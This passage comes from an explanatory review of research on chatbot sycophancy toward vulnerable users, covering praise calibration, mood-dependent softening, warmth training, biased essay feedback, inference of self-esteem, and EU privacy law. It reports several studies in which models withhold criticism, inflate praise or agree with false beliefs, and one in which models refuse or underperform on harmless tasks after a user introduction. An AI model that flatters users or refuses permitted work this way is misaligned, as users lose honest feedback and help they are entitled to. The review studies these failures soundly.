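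The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had about average anxiety, scoring 51.3 on a scale where the average young person scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Those who preferred the transparent chatbot, only about 35 people, averaged 44.9, so the gap arose mainly because they were less anxious than average. The study suggests that anxious adolescents like warm, affirming chatbots at least as much as others do. Since participants only read conversations, it doesn't show whether using such a chatbot would help or harm them.

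### When praise feeds grandiose beliefs

Some users are vulnerable for the opposite reason. They are prone to believe that they have made a historic discovery or have a special mission, and may accept praise too readily. Du and colleagues mention an app developer who, after long conversations with chatbots, came to believe they were living in an AI simulation. Batista and Griffiths' analysis shows how a conversation might lead to such a belief without the user being irrational at every step. Each affirming reply looks like new evidence to the user, although the assistant fitted it to what the user already believed.

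For such a user, an assistant would have to examine the claim and explain what is wrong with it. Leaving out "incredibly" is not enough, because even a modest phrase like "You're onto something" endorses the belief. In the simulated chats with delusional users that Lee described, the instruction that made a large difference was to stop reinforcing users' beliefs to please them.

The danger is probably concentrated in a small number of people. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic AI didn't lead people to rate themselves more favourably relative to the average person (*d* = 0.06, *p* = .263), and there was only weak evidence that it did so relative to specific people in their lives (*d* = 0.11, *p* = .080). Earlier experiments with single conversations had found some inflation of self-ratings, so the effect may be small or short-lived in most users. But a trial of ordinary adults is unlikely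 to include many who are close to a delusion, and no researcher could ethically assign people in that state to weeks of flattery.

Grandiosity also complicates the case for fitting praise to self-esteem. An assistant that did this would save its strongest praise for confident users, and it could easily mistake a grandiose user for a confident one. In the observations of parents and children at home, inflated praise predicted later narcissism only in children with high self-esteem, which suggests a similar risk.

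### A trial that would test praise directly

None of these trials varied the wording of an assistant's praise and then tested whether its effect depended on self-esteem. An experiment that did so could be fairly simple. Adults would fill in the Rosenberg scale several days before the trial, so that the questions didn't prime them. The scale would be an improvement on the museum's questionnaire, since its alpha was .93 in Marigold and colleagues' first study, compared with .64 for the children. Each participant would then write a short cover letter and get feedback from an assistant. The advice would be the same quality for everyone, and only the opening sentence would differ:

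- **No praise:** "Thanks for sharing your letter."
- **Modest praise:** "This is a clear letter."
- **Inflated praise:** "This is an incredibly clear letter."

The researchers would use only letters that independent judges considered clear, so that modest praise would be accurate. They could use items from Rehani and colleagues' scale to check that the wording had changed how flattering the assistant seemed without making it seem more agreeable.

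Participants would next choose between an easy writing task and a harder one from which they could learn more. A week later, the researchers would invite them to write another letter and record who did, how long they took to start and how good the letter was. Unlike ratings of the assistant, these measures would show whether praise changes what people do next. Before choosing a task, a random half would also say how good they thought the assistant expected their next letter to be. If inflated praise discourages people by raising the standard, those who received it should report higher expectations. Asking only half would show whether the question itself affects the choice.

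The published figures for the drawing experiment imply that the difference between the effects of inflated and modest praise on children's choices changed by about 0.47 standard deviations for each standard deviation of self-esteem. First estimates tend to be too high, so planning for half that would be sensible. A study would then need about 380 people per wording, or 1,140 for all three, to have a 90% chance of detecting the interaction between two wordings. The three-week trial recruited more people than that.

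A sample of ordinary adults would still include only about 38 people per wording with self-esteem scores in the lowest tenth, too few to measure the effect on them precisely. The researchers should therefore recruit extra people with low scores. They could also tell half the participants that a human careers adviser had written the feedback, as Cheng and colleagues did with advice about conflicts. This would require roughly twice as many participants, but it would test whether people adopt a standard from a machine as readily as from a person.

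## What assistants do when they are told a user is vulnerable

Nobody appears to have run that trial, but several teams have told models something about the user, for example that the user was lonely or had a learning disability, and compared the replies with those the models gave without that information. If the findings on children hold for adults, an insecure user should get modest praise and the same criticism as anyone else. The models in these studies tended not to do this. They withheld criticism from users in a low mood, and gave several groups of pupils more praise and less criticism for the same essay.

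None of the teams described a user as having low self-esteem, so their studies are only loosely comparable to the experiments on children. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released newer ones.

### The same story from a stranger and from the user

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers first asked each model to evaluate "the narrator", using five versions of the question and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the post on its own, as if the user had written it. Another model, GPT-4.1, classified whether each reply implied that the writer had acted wrongly, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (kappa = 0.78).

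In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk at college. The juror kept quiet about this and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when asked about the juror. When it replied to the juror directly, it only raised some procedural concerns, and it was milder still when told that the juror had been feeling sad.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 faulted 188 of the 200 narrators but withheld that verdict from 52 of them (27.7%) when it replied to the user, the lowest share of the seven models. GPT-5 withheld 40.6% of its critical verdicts, and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 81 of 175 (46.3%). Changes in the other direction were rare, so Claude still told users they had acted wrongly in about two-thirds of all cases, compared with just under half for Llama.

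Part of this gap may come from the difference in what was requested rather than from an attempt to please the user. The first message included a request for an evaluation and the second added no request to the post, so a model might reasonably have treated the second as an invitation to sympathise. The tests of mood avoid this problem because the post and the way it was presented stayed the same.

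### Adding a note about the user's mood

For those tests, Li and colleagues added a description of the user's recent mood to the system prompt, much as an assistant with a memory might store it. On average, describing the user as lonely raised the share of criticism withheld by 12.9 percentage points, and describing them as distressed raised it by 10.3. The increases were largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 17 to 25 points depending on the mood, and smallest for Claude and Llama.

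However, a note that the user was joyful also raised the share, by 7.8 points. The note about loneliness raised it only about five points more than that. The researchers didn't test a note with no emotional content, such as the user's home town, so some of the effect may come from including any personal detail about the user.

Claude reacted much more to a user's mood when the user had mentioned it earlier in the conversation than when it came from stored notes. Distress mentioned in conversation raised the share of criticism Claude withheld by 16.0 points. GPT-4o's changes were small in both cases. A developer who tested Claude only with stored notes would have underestimated how much it softens its replies to someone who says they are struggling.

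The same team also tested 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. When the user was in a negative mood, most models became less likely to endorse an opinion outright but more likely to take no position, so the drop in endorsements isn't clearly an improvement. Among opinions that GPT-4o had disagreed with when they came from a stranger, distress raised the share of replies without a position by 57.9 percentage points. That figure covers only about 38 opinions, since GPT-4o seldom disagreed completely. Claude's replies to opinions hardly changed with the user's mood.

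Li and colleagues call this retreat "evasive sycophancy" and describe several forms of it. Gemini often restated the opinion and added that the issue was complex. DeepSeek-V3 turned to the user's feelings, and GPT-5 asked questions that led away from the claim. A reply of this kind to the cover letter might say that there are many ways to structure a letter and that it is natural to feel nervous. The applicant could easily mistake that for a balanced assessment and leave the allotment in the last paragraph.

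Models also used more hedges, such as "I think", in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and mood, and more emphatic words, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", in 42. The increase in emphatic words is the closest the study came to measuring inflated praise, but it is weak evidence because such words can emphasise anything, including how valid a feeling is, and the paper describes their variation between moods and the baseline as modest.

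### What a neutral comparison changes

A study of mental-health disclosure shows how much a neutral comparison can matter. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave eight models multi-step tasks that required software tools. The relevant results come from 176 benign tasks, harmless counterparts of tasks designed to test misuse. In one condition, the user gave no personal information. In another, they introduced themselves as a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels. In the third, they gave the same introduction and added, "I have a mental health condition."

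A judge model scored how well each task was completed. The table gives the change in the average score, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that remained significant after Yildirim corrected for testing eight models.

| Model | Introduction added | Disclosure added to introduction | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +1.4 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT 5-mini | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
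| GPT 5.2 | −6.6* | −3.8 | −10.4* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.0* | −1.3 | −5.3* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.6* | −3.2 | −12.8* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −8.8* | −6.2 | −14.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.1 | −5.0 | −8.1* |

The disclosure itself had no statistically significant effect after correction. The last column shows five models doing worse when the user gave both the introduction and the disclosure, but for four of the five, more than half of the drop came from the introduction about work and films. Refusals followed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate on these harmless tasks rose 18.2 points when the user gave both pieces of information, but 10.2 points of that came from the introduction alone. The further rise after the disclosure was not statistically significant after correction.

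The disclosure may still have had a small effect. All eight estimates in the middle column are negative, averaging about −3.1 points, and the study could easily have missed a difference of that size in any one model. But the models all attempted the same tasks, so the eight estimates aren't independent. If the effect is real, these users are getting less help, which is a different harm from too much praise.

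Distress may matter less than what the user asks for. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested nine models that anyone can download, adding different opening lines to the same message. They used conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the writer to be at fault, and statements that rested on an unsupported assumption, such as that someone "just wants another reason to lecture me". In a check on some of these items, the share of replies that sided with the user changed as follows:

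| Line added to the message | Conflicts | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| A plea for reassurance | +15 points | +22 points |
| An expression of distress | +5 points | −1 point |
| A request for independent judgement | −4 points | −20 points |

The effect of distress on the statements was so close to zero that rewording the line reversed its direction. A plea for reassurance had a larger effect than distress in both cases. Most of the models were small, but the result gives some support to letting users choose their feedback, because applicants can control what they ask for more easily than how they feel.

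### Training a model to sound warm

Developers can also make a model warmer through training, before anyone uses it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this changes. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

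Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points. Expressions of happiness, anger or closeness to the model didn't change the gap significantly, while admiration for the model or deference to it reduced the gap to 5.24 points. These results are better evidence than the tests with mood notes that sadness itself matters, because other personal remarks didn't have the same effect.

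The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the researchers' example, a user says they are feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. Across the tasks, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

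Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates.

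This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' experiment, in which a warm tone had no detectable effect on people's judgement of a conflict, because they changed the tone of a reply but kept its verdict. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to use a warmer tone, the content of the answers changed too. Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect, so choosing a friendly personality in the settings might also make the answers the applicant gets somewhat less accurate.

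Ibrahim and colleagues' main results concern questions of fact, but they also report early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

### One essay, different pupils

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) is more relevant to praise for work than the studies of mood and warmth, which provide little evidence about it. The researchers asked four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama) to comment as a teacher would on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders, who are usually 13 or 14. For each essay, they changed only a sentence about the pupil, such as "The student is female" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class."

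They then looked for words that were reliably more common under one label than under its counterpart, for example Black compared with White. For each label, they kept the 20 most distinctive words and calculated what percentage of the words in the feedback came from that list, leaving out very common words and those specific to the essay topic. The last two columns below give that percentage when the models had no information about the pupil, and how many percentage points the label added.

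| Label (compared with) | More common | Less common | Usual share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving (high-achieving) | should, spelling, error, unclear | great, compelling, excellent | 10.6% | +2.4 |
| English learner (no label) | spelling, correct, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% | +3.8 |
| Learning disability (no label) | great, let's, easier, simpler | vague, reasoning, analysis | 3.3% | +3.3 |
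| Black (White) | great, excellent, powerful | unclear, correct, evidence | 1.0% | +1.9 |
| Hispanic (White) | cultural, family, English | evidence, argument, reasoning | 1.7% | +2.0 |
| Asian (White) | respect, polished, great | vague, confusing, evidence | 2.4% | +1.4 |
| Female (male) | love, wonderful, appreciate | specific, explain, data | 6.1% | +0.6 |
| Unmotivated (motivated) | let's, great, love | correct, grammatical, nuanced | 5.8% | +4.3 |

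Pupils labelled low-achieving got less praise and brief feedback that concentrated on mistakes, while the same essay from a supposed high achiever received compliments and suggestions for developing the argument. Under Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure, the low-achieving label would instead justify more praise for the same essay, because the measure allows more praise when someone does better than expected.

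Tan and colleagues report the reverse for most of the other groups. Pupils described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. Researchers call the extra praise positive feedback bias and the reduced criticism feedback withholding bias, terms that come from studies of human teachers. In one of these studies, evaluators who worried about appearing racist held back criticism from minority students.

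The praise was sometimes stereotyped. The models used "powerful" as a compliment only for Black pupils, and told girls "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" They told unmotivated pupils "I love this example!" but asked motivated ones to rephrase a sentence, which may have taught the motivated pupils more about writing.

The regression figures are less conclusive than they look because Tan and colleagues chose each list for words that were more common under that label, then measured how common they were in the same feedback. Some increase was bound to appear. The figures are more useful for comparing labels. For instance, calling a pupil unmotivated changed the feedback more than calling them female did. The figures also don't measure praise alone, since the lists for Black and unmotivated pupils both include "great", but also words such as "historical" and "explain" that aren't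 praise. When the researchers gave only a name associated with a race or sex, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Newer models also respond to cues about sex, though in a different way. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on another 600 essays. In some tests they stated the author's sex, and only the GPT and Llama models reacted. In others they swapped words such as "he" and "she" within the essay, and feedback from all six models changed more when male words became female than the other way round. Comments tended to be more controlling under female cues and to leave the writer more choices under male cues. This doesn't conflict with the warmer language Tan and colleagues found for girls, because a comment can be both affectionate and controlling.

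When an assistant hasn't been told that a user is vulnerable, its praise can match the quality of the work fairly closely. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, analysed GPT-4's comments on a mock statistics exam that 70 students took in Munich. Remarks such as "Well done!" appeared in 68% of the 276 comments they coded, and far more often on answers that earned full marks than on those that earned zero. The system prompt had asked for positive, motivating language, but the model also had the correct solutions and the scoring guidelines. Essays and cover letters come with neither, so assumptions about the writer have more room to affect the feedback.

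### Compared with what adults do

Adults who wrote to imaginary children gave inflated praise more often to those with low self-esteem, apparently to help them. Models seem to do something similar for a pupil described as unmotivated, whom they praised with words like "great" and "love". The resemblance is weaker for users in a low mood, because the models mainly left out criticism, and the studies with children didn't measure whether adults did the same. The low-achieving pupil got the least encouragement, though models might have been expected to encourage that pupil too.

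Models are gentler with some users who might be struggling than with others, depending on how the user is labelled. The labels that brought more praise often described groups that people stereotype or fear offending. With insecure users, the most likely mistake is still the one adults make, which is to inflate praise, but this is inferred from evidence about moods and motivation.

Researchers could test this with little effort by giving models the descriptions the adults received and asking them what they would say about the child's drawing. The coding rules already exist, and the adults' answers would provide a comparison. If a model showed the same gap as the adults, about 170 pieces of praise for each kind of child would give a 90% chance of detecting it. Adding a third, neutral description of the child would avoid the problem with the mood notes.

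### When softening is kind

People routinely soften hard truths for a struggling friend, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing they do this to preserve relationships and avoid conflict. An assistant that does the same isn't obviously at fault. Someone in distress may not take in a list of faults, and someone who describes a quarrel late at night may want company more than a judgment about who was right. Similarly, Tan and colleagues think adapting feedback to a pupil may be better than ignoring who the pupil is, provided the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. A pupil learning English, for example, may well want help with spelling.

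This defence is weaker when the assistant omits the criticism altogether, because a lonely user may have nobody else to point out the problem. Li and colleagues collected only one reply to each post, so their results can't show whether a model would have raised the problem later or not at all. The essays are a clearer case because they were identical and the pupils needed the comments to revise them, so a weak argument deserved the same attention whoever had written it.

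### Training tone and verdict separately

Li and colleagues suggest that developers separate empathic tone from the model's verdict during training, which requires a way to measure the two separately. *FIGS* (2026) tested whether an automatic judge could do so, using 50 pairs of replies to people who wanted advice or support. The replies in each pair differed only in their conclusion, which was justified in one and simply agreed with the user in the other. In 48 of the 50 pairs, the judge flagged only the reply that simply agreed, so it was not mistaking warmth for sycophancy. Real replies rarely separate sympathy from the conclusion so clearly, and may be harder to judge.

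Improving tone alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), which reports training experiments on small models, concludes that developers have to target the tendency to seek agreement directly. It proposes rewards that score empathy and correctness together. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar and also suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

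The way developers combine the two scores could change which reply ranks higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, a warm reply that wrongly calls the applicant's letter ready might score 0.9 for warmth and 0 for accuracy, while a curt one that mentions the buried allotment might score 0.2 for warmth and 1 for accuracy. If developers add the scores but count warmth twice, the misleading reply wins by 1.8 to 1.4. If they count warmth only when the verdict is right, the misleading reply scores 0 and loses. A reply that is both warm and accurate ranks first under either rule, so the choice of rule matters most while the model still has trouble producing such replies.

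Developers would also need to know the right verdict on a letter. They could reward the model for giving the user the same verdict it gives when it believes a stranger wrote the letter. This would discourage the model from changing its verdict to suit the user, but it wouldn't make the verdict correct. When Li and colleagues presented the 200 conflicts as a stranger's, Claude faulted the narrator in 94% of them and Qwen 2.5 in only 58%. Both models could become perfectly consistent and still disagree about more than a third of the conflicts.

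## How accurately vulnerability can be inferred, and what the law allows

In those studies, researchers told the models who the user was, but an assistant in ordinary use has to find out some other way. The person who wrote the cover letter might say, "I've never been any good at selling myself, or at anything else." The system might infer low self-esteem from the letter, the rest of the conversation or saved notes from earlier ones. Or someone else might supply the information, as when a school connects its pupils' records to a tool that comments on essays.

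Users have the most control over information about their vulnerability when they volunteer it, because they know what they disclosed and can correct a misunderstanding. They have much less when a school supplies it. Tan and colleagues describe databases that link pupils' test scores, attendance and disciplinary records with their race, sex and economic status, and some adaptive systems also use information about motivation. American school districts are already piloting tools such as MagicSchool and Khanmigo for feedback on writing. A teacher who has known a pupil for a year may judge their confidence better than software can, but the resulting label may remain after the problem has gone, and the pupil may never see it.

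### Inferring self-esteem from text

No published test seems to measure how well a language model can predict an adult's Rosenberg score from their conversations with an assistant. *Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation* describes a detector of low self-esteem in Reddit posts, but three postgraduate students supplied its labels by reading the posts. The students agreed well (kappa = 0.79), so a model can probably learn what readers take for low self-esteem. That doesn't show whether the people who wrote the posts would score low on a questionnaire.

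The closest test on real conversations with an assistant is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the histories of 766 people who had also completed a questionnaire about recent depression symptoms. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms used words like "I" and "me" more often than the others. Sustained self-blame or feelings of worthlessness appeared in 2.0% of their conversations, compared with 0.7% for the others.

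These average differences were of little use for identifying individuals. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.591, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It identified 48.7% of the people with at least moderate symptoms. Of the people it flagged, 34.1% had such symptoms, compared with about 25% if people were picked at random. The classifier counted types of words, so a language model that follows the meaning of a conversation might do better.

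Studies give only limited reason to expect that language models can infer vulnerability accurately. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews with 518 people, comparing the models' inferences with each person's answers to a short personality questionnaire. The highest correlation for any question was 0.27, and none exceeded 0.15 for neuroticism, the trait that probably overlaps most with low self-esteem. A related model gave nearly the same scores each time the test was repeated, which could make its judgements seem more trustworthy than they were.

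*Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) reports better results with a scale that includes self-acceptance. The researchers had twelve models predict well-being from transcripts of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about life in lockdown. The best statistically significant correlation was 0.44, so the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in well-being. The paper also reports correlations of up to 0.8, but the researchers got these by discarding the people whose scores the model had predicted worst, which a developer couldn't do without already knowing everyone's true score. Every model also underestimated well-being on average, so a system with a fixed cut-off could flag too many people as vulnerable.

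More text doesn't necessarily make inferences accurate. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, gave ten models access to private Instagram messages from 80 American adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts, and had the models predict the adolescents' answers to eight questionnaires. With the better of two methods for searching the messages, the correlations between predicted and actual answers were 0.38 for how often the adolescents had discussed mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. For the other five questionnaires, on topics such as belonging and comparing oneself with others, correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.06 across both methods.

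Self-esteem wasn't among the eight, but it is a person's opinion of themselves, so it probably resembles the experiences that the models couldn't infer. They often inferred from supportive messages that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent's own answers indicated otherwise. A more targeted search of the messages made predictions of support slightly worse. Anyone can download the models tested, and stronger ones may find more clues, but only if the messages contain them.

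*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) studied 668 ChatGPT users. Its model inferred traits such as emotional stability with up to 60% accuracy, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). That may be less accurate than it sounds, depending on the number of categories. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two equally common categories and 33% with three.

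Assistants seem to learn more by asking. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot that encouraged people to talk about themselves inferred their personality with an average correlation of 0.44. *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* reports that answers to direct questions about well-being predict questionnaire scores considerably better than social media posts do. If a developer has to ask users about their self-esteem to measure it well, it would be simpler to ask what kind of feedback they want.

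A cover letter is a particularly poor source because its formal style can hide who the writer is. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to match three short texts to three people of known age and sex. One item paired a formal style with a young writer, and most models got it wrong with high confidence. At least one model, the least accurate and most confident of the six, then explained its mistake fluently. The study was small and built around a misleading example, but job applicants write formally on purpose.

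### Errors in OpenAI's age prediction

Since January 2026, OpenAI has inferred one kind of vulnerability on a large scale by estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as account age, the times of day someone is active and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically gives users it takes for minors a version with stronger protections.

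Neither the launch announcement nor the help page gives error rates. The best available figure is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million minors.

An outside test suggests that some minors may be very hard to detect. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. The accounts never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Test accounts may not behave like a real teenager's, so the result can't be turned into an error rate. It is still unknown how often the system misses teenagers who gave a false age, as the institute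 pointed out when the teen version launched.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system also puts some adults in the teen version, and that they disliked having to give up privacy to get out. They can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document, after which OpenAI stops predicting it.

Age is much easier to infer than self-esteem. Everyone has a true age, and most adults can prove theirs. If an assistant wrongly classed someone as insecure, they would have no document to show and could hardly prove their confidence without disclosing more about themselves.

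### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have low self-esteem, and a detector catches 70% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. It would flag 70 people correctly and 180 wrongly, so only 28% of its 250 flags would be right. It would also miss 30 people with low self-esteem.

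These figures are illustrative and more favorable than the evidence supports. The table applies alternative figures to the same 1,000 users. The third row assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the detector is as good as the best of Loweimi and colleagues' models. The last row uses the error rates implied by Sehgal and colleagues' results on depression.

| Detector | People flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Share of flags that are right |
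|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 20% | 250 | 70 | 30 | 28% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 5% | 115 | 70 | 30 | 61% |
| Correlates 0.44 with self-esteem, flags the lowest quarter | 250 | 54 | 46 | 22% |
| As accurate as the depression classifier | 338 | 49 | 51 | 14% |

Reducing false alarms helps most, because they come from the much larger group. Age prediction has the same problem. If a billion people use ChatGPT and 100 million of them are minors, every 1% of adults wrongly flagged as minors is nine million people.

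### What a mistake costs

Whether 28% is good enough depends on what the assistant does with a flag. Suppose it only switches to modest praise for the people it flags and uses inflated praise for everyone else. Suppose also that inflated praise would discourage all 100 users with low self-esteem and encourage 309 of the others, in line with the earlier estimate from the drawing experiment. If the detector's false alarms fall evenly on the other 900, the results are:

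| Rule | Discouraged | Missing out on encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated praise for all | 100 | 0 |
| Modest praise for all | 0 | 309 |
| Detector that catches 70% and wrongly flags 20% | 30 | 62 |
| Detector as accurate as the depression classifier | 51 | 99 |

The 70% detector does better than both uniform rules for anyone who thinks discouraging a person is between 0.9 and 8.2 times as bad as failing to encourage one. With the weaker detector, that range shrinks to about 2.0 to 4.1 times, so a poor detector can still be useful, but only to people who weigh the two harms within a fairly narrow range. The calculation also assumes that both effects of inflated praise are real, and the evidence for each is weak.

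Being wrongly flagged as vulnerable does little harm here. A confident applicant reads "This is a clear letter" instead of "This is an incredibly clear letter" and perhaps feels less inspired. If modest praise is so harmless, a developer might as well give it to everyone and not build a detector.

More intrusive responses would do more harm. If the assistant withheld criticism from the 250 people it flagged, any of them could send a letter with its best point buried in the last paragraph, so even the 70 correct flags would do harm. Locking the praise setting for all 250 would override the choices of 180 adults who did not need protection, and would be hard paternalism towards many of the other 70. Alerting a parent, teacher or employer would be worse still, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

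Missed cases also matter more when people rely on the system. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A parent who trusted the alerts might have been less watchful than one without an alert system.

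### Privacy objections

Many people who ask for help with a letter don't expect a psychological assessment. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats such unexpected inferences as a privacy problem in their own right, because separate remarks can together reveal something the user never meant to disclose. A person might mention a rejection, a sleepless night and an argument with a sister on different days without considering any of these remarks revealing.

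Memory features preserve such remarks across conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information. More than 95% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory were saved without the user asking. Some entries turned a passing symptom into a lasting trait. In this way, "I feel useless today" could become a note that the user has low self-esteem, and still affect replies a year later.

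A company could also use signs of insecurity in such a note to decide whom to flatter more, since flattery makes people more likely to return, or to sell advertisements for self-help courses. None of the evidence here shows that a developer does this, but personality prediction has a bad history. Zhu and colleagues mention the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which followed work on inferring people's traits from their Facebook likes. OpenAI limits one such use by showing no advertisements to accounts it classes as belonging to teenagers.

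Discovering the label could itself be hurtful. An applicant who asks the assistant what it remembers and reads "User is insecure about their abilities" may take this as a judgment based on hundreds of their messages. A wrong label is insulting, while an accurate one may confirm what they feared other people could see and make them doubt every kind remark the assistant has made.

### What European law says

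Two European Union laws bear directly on these practices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risks.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to "evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as their health, interests or behaviour. Inferring low self-esteem from a user's messages fits this definition, even if the inference is wrong. The developer needs a legal basis for profiling, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the user's own interests don't override. It must also tell users how it uses their data, give them access to it and correct errors. Users can object to profiling based on legitimate interests, and if the profiling is for direct marketing, the developer must always stop when they object.

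Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Leaving "incredibly" out of a compliment is surely too minor to count, but blocking someone's access to a service might count.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data, including data about mental health, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Low self-esteem is not a diagnosis, and the GDPR doesn't mention it, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9's categories of sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it ruled that they include data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. In 2024 it ruled that data in online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else.

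A note that a user likes plain feedback is probably ordinary personal data, while a note that they show signs of depression is almost certainly health data. A note that they have low self-esteem is harder to classify. A developer would find it hard to justify calling it ordinary data if the system had inferred it from conversations about therapy or self-harm.

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if this materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Low self-esteem is not on that list, but the rule could still protect an insecure child because of their age, or an adult whose low self-esteem is part of a disabling mental illness. Modest praise wouldn't violate the rule, because it does no significant harm, but an assistant that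 exploited a teenager's insecurity to keep them dependent on it might. Article 5 also prohibits certain manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is, but again only where significant harm is involved.

Another part of Article 5 prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban probably wouldn't cover an essay tool that looked for low self-esteem in pupils' writing. Self-esteem is a lasting attitude rather than an emotion, although the Act's recitals do list shame and satisfaction as emotions. More importantly, the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban doesn't repeat that condition, but the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines apply it to the ban and exclude the analysis of written text. Under those guidelines, a school's tutoring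 system could look for shame in what a pupil types but not in the pupil's tone of voice. The GDPR would still apply to both.

School tools may face other duties, because the Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to both laws. The proposal would not have added low self-esteem to the protected vulnerabilities or extended the definition of emotion recognition to text. Negotiations continued into 2026, so developers should check the current consolidated texts, especially for when each rule applies.

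These laws may already affect what companies release. In January 2026, OpenAI said age prediction would reach the EU within weeks, once it had accounted for "regional requirements". Notebookcheck found the same promise on OpenAI's help page in August. OpenAI didn't specify which requirements it meant.

### Responding without a stored profile

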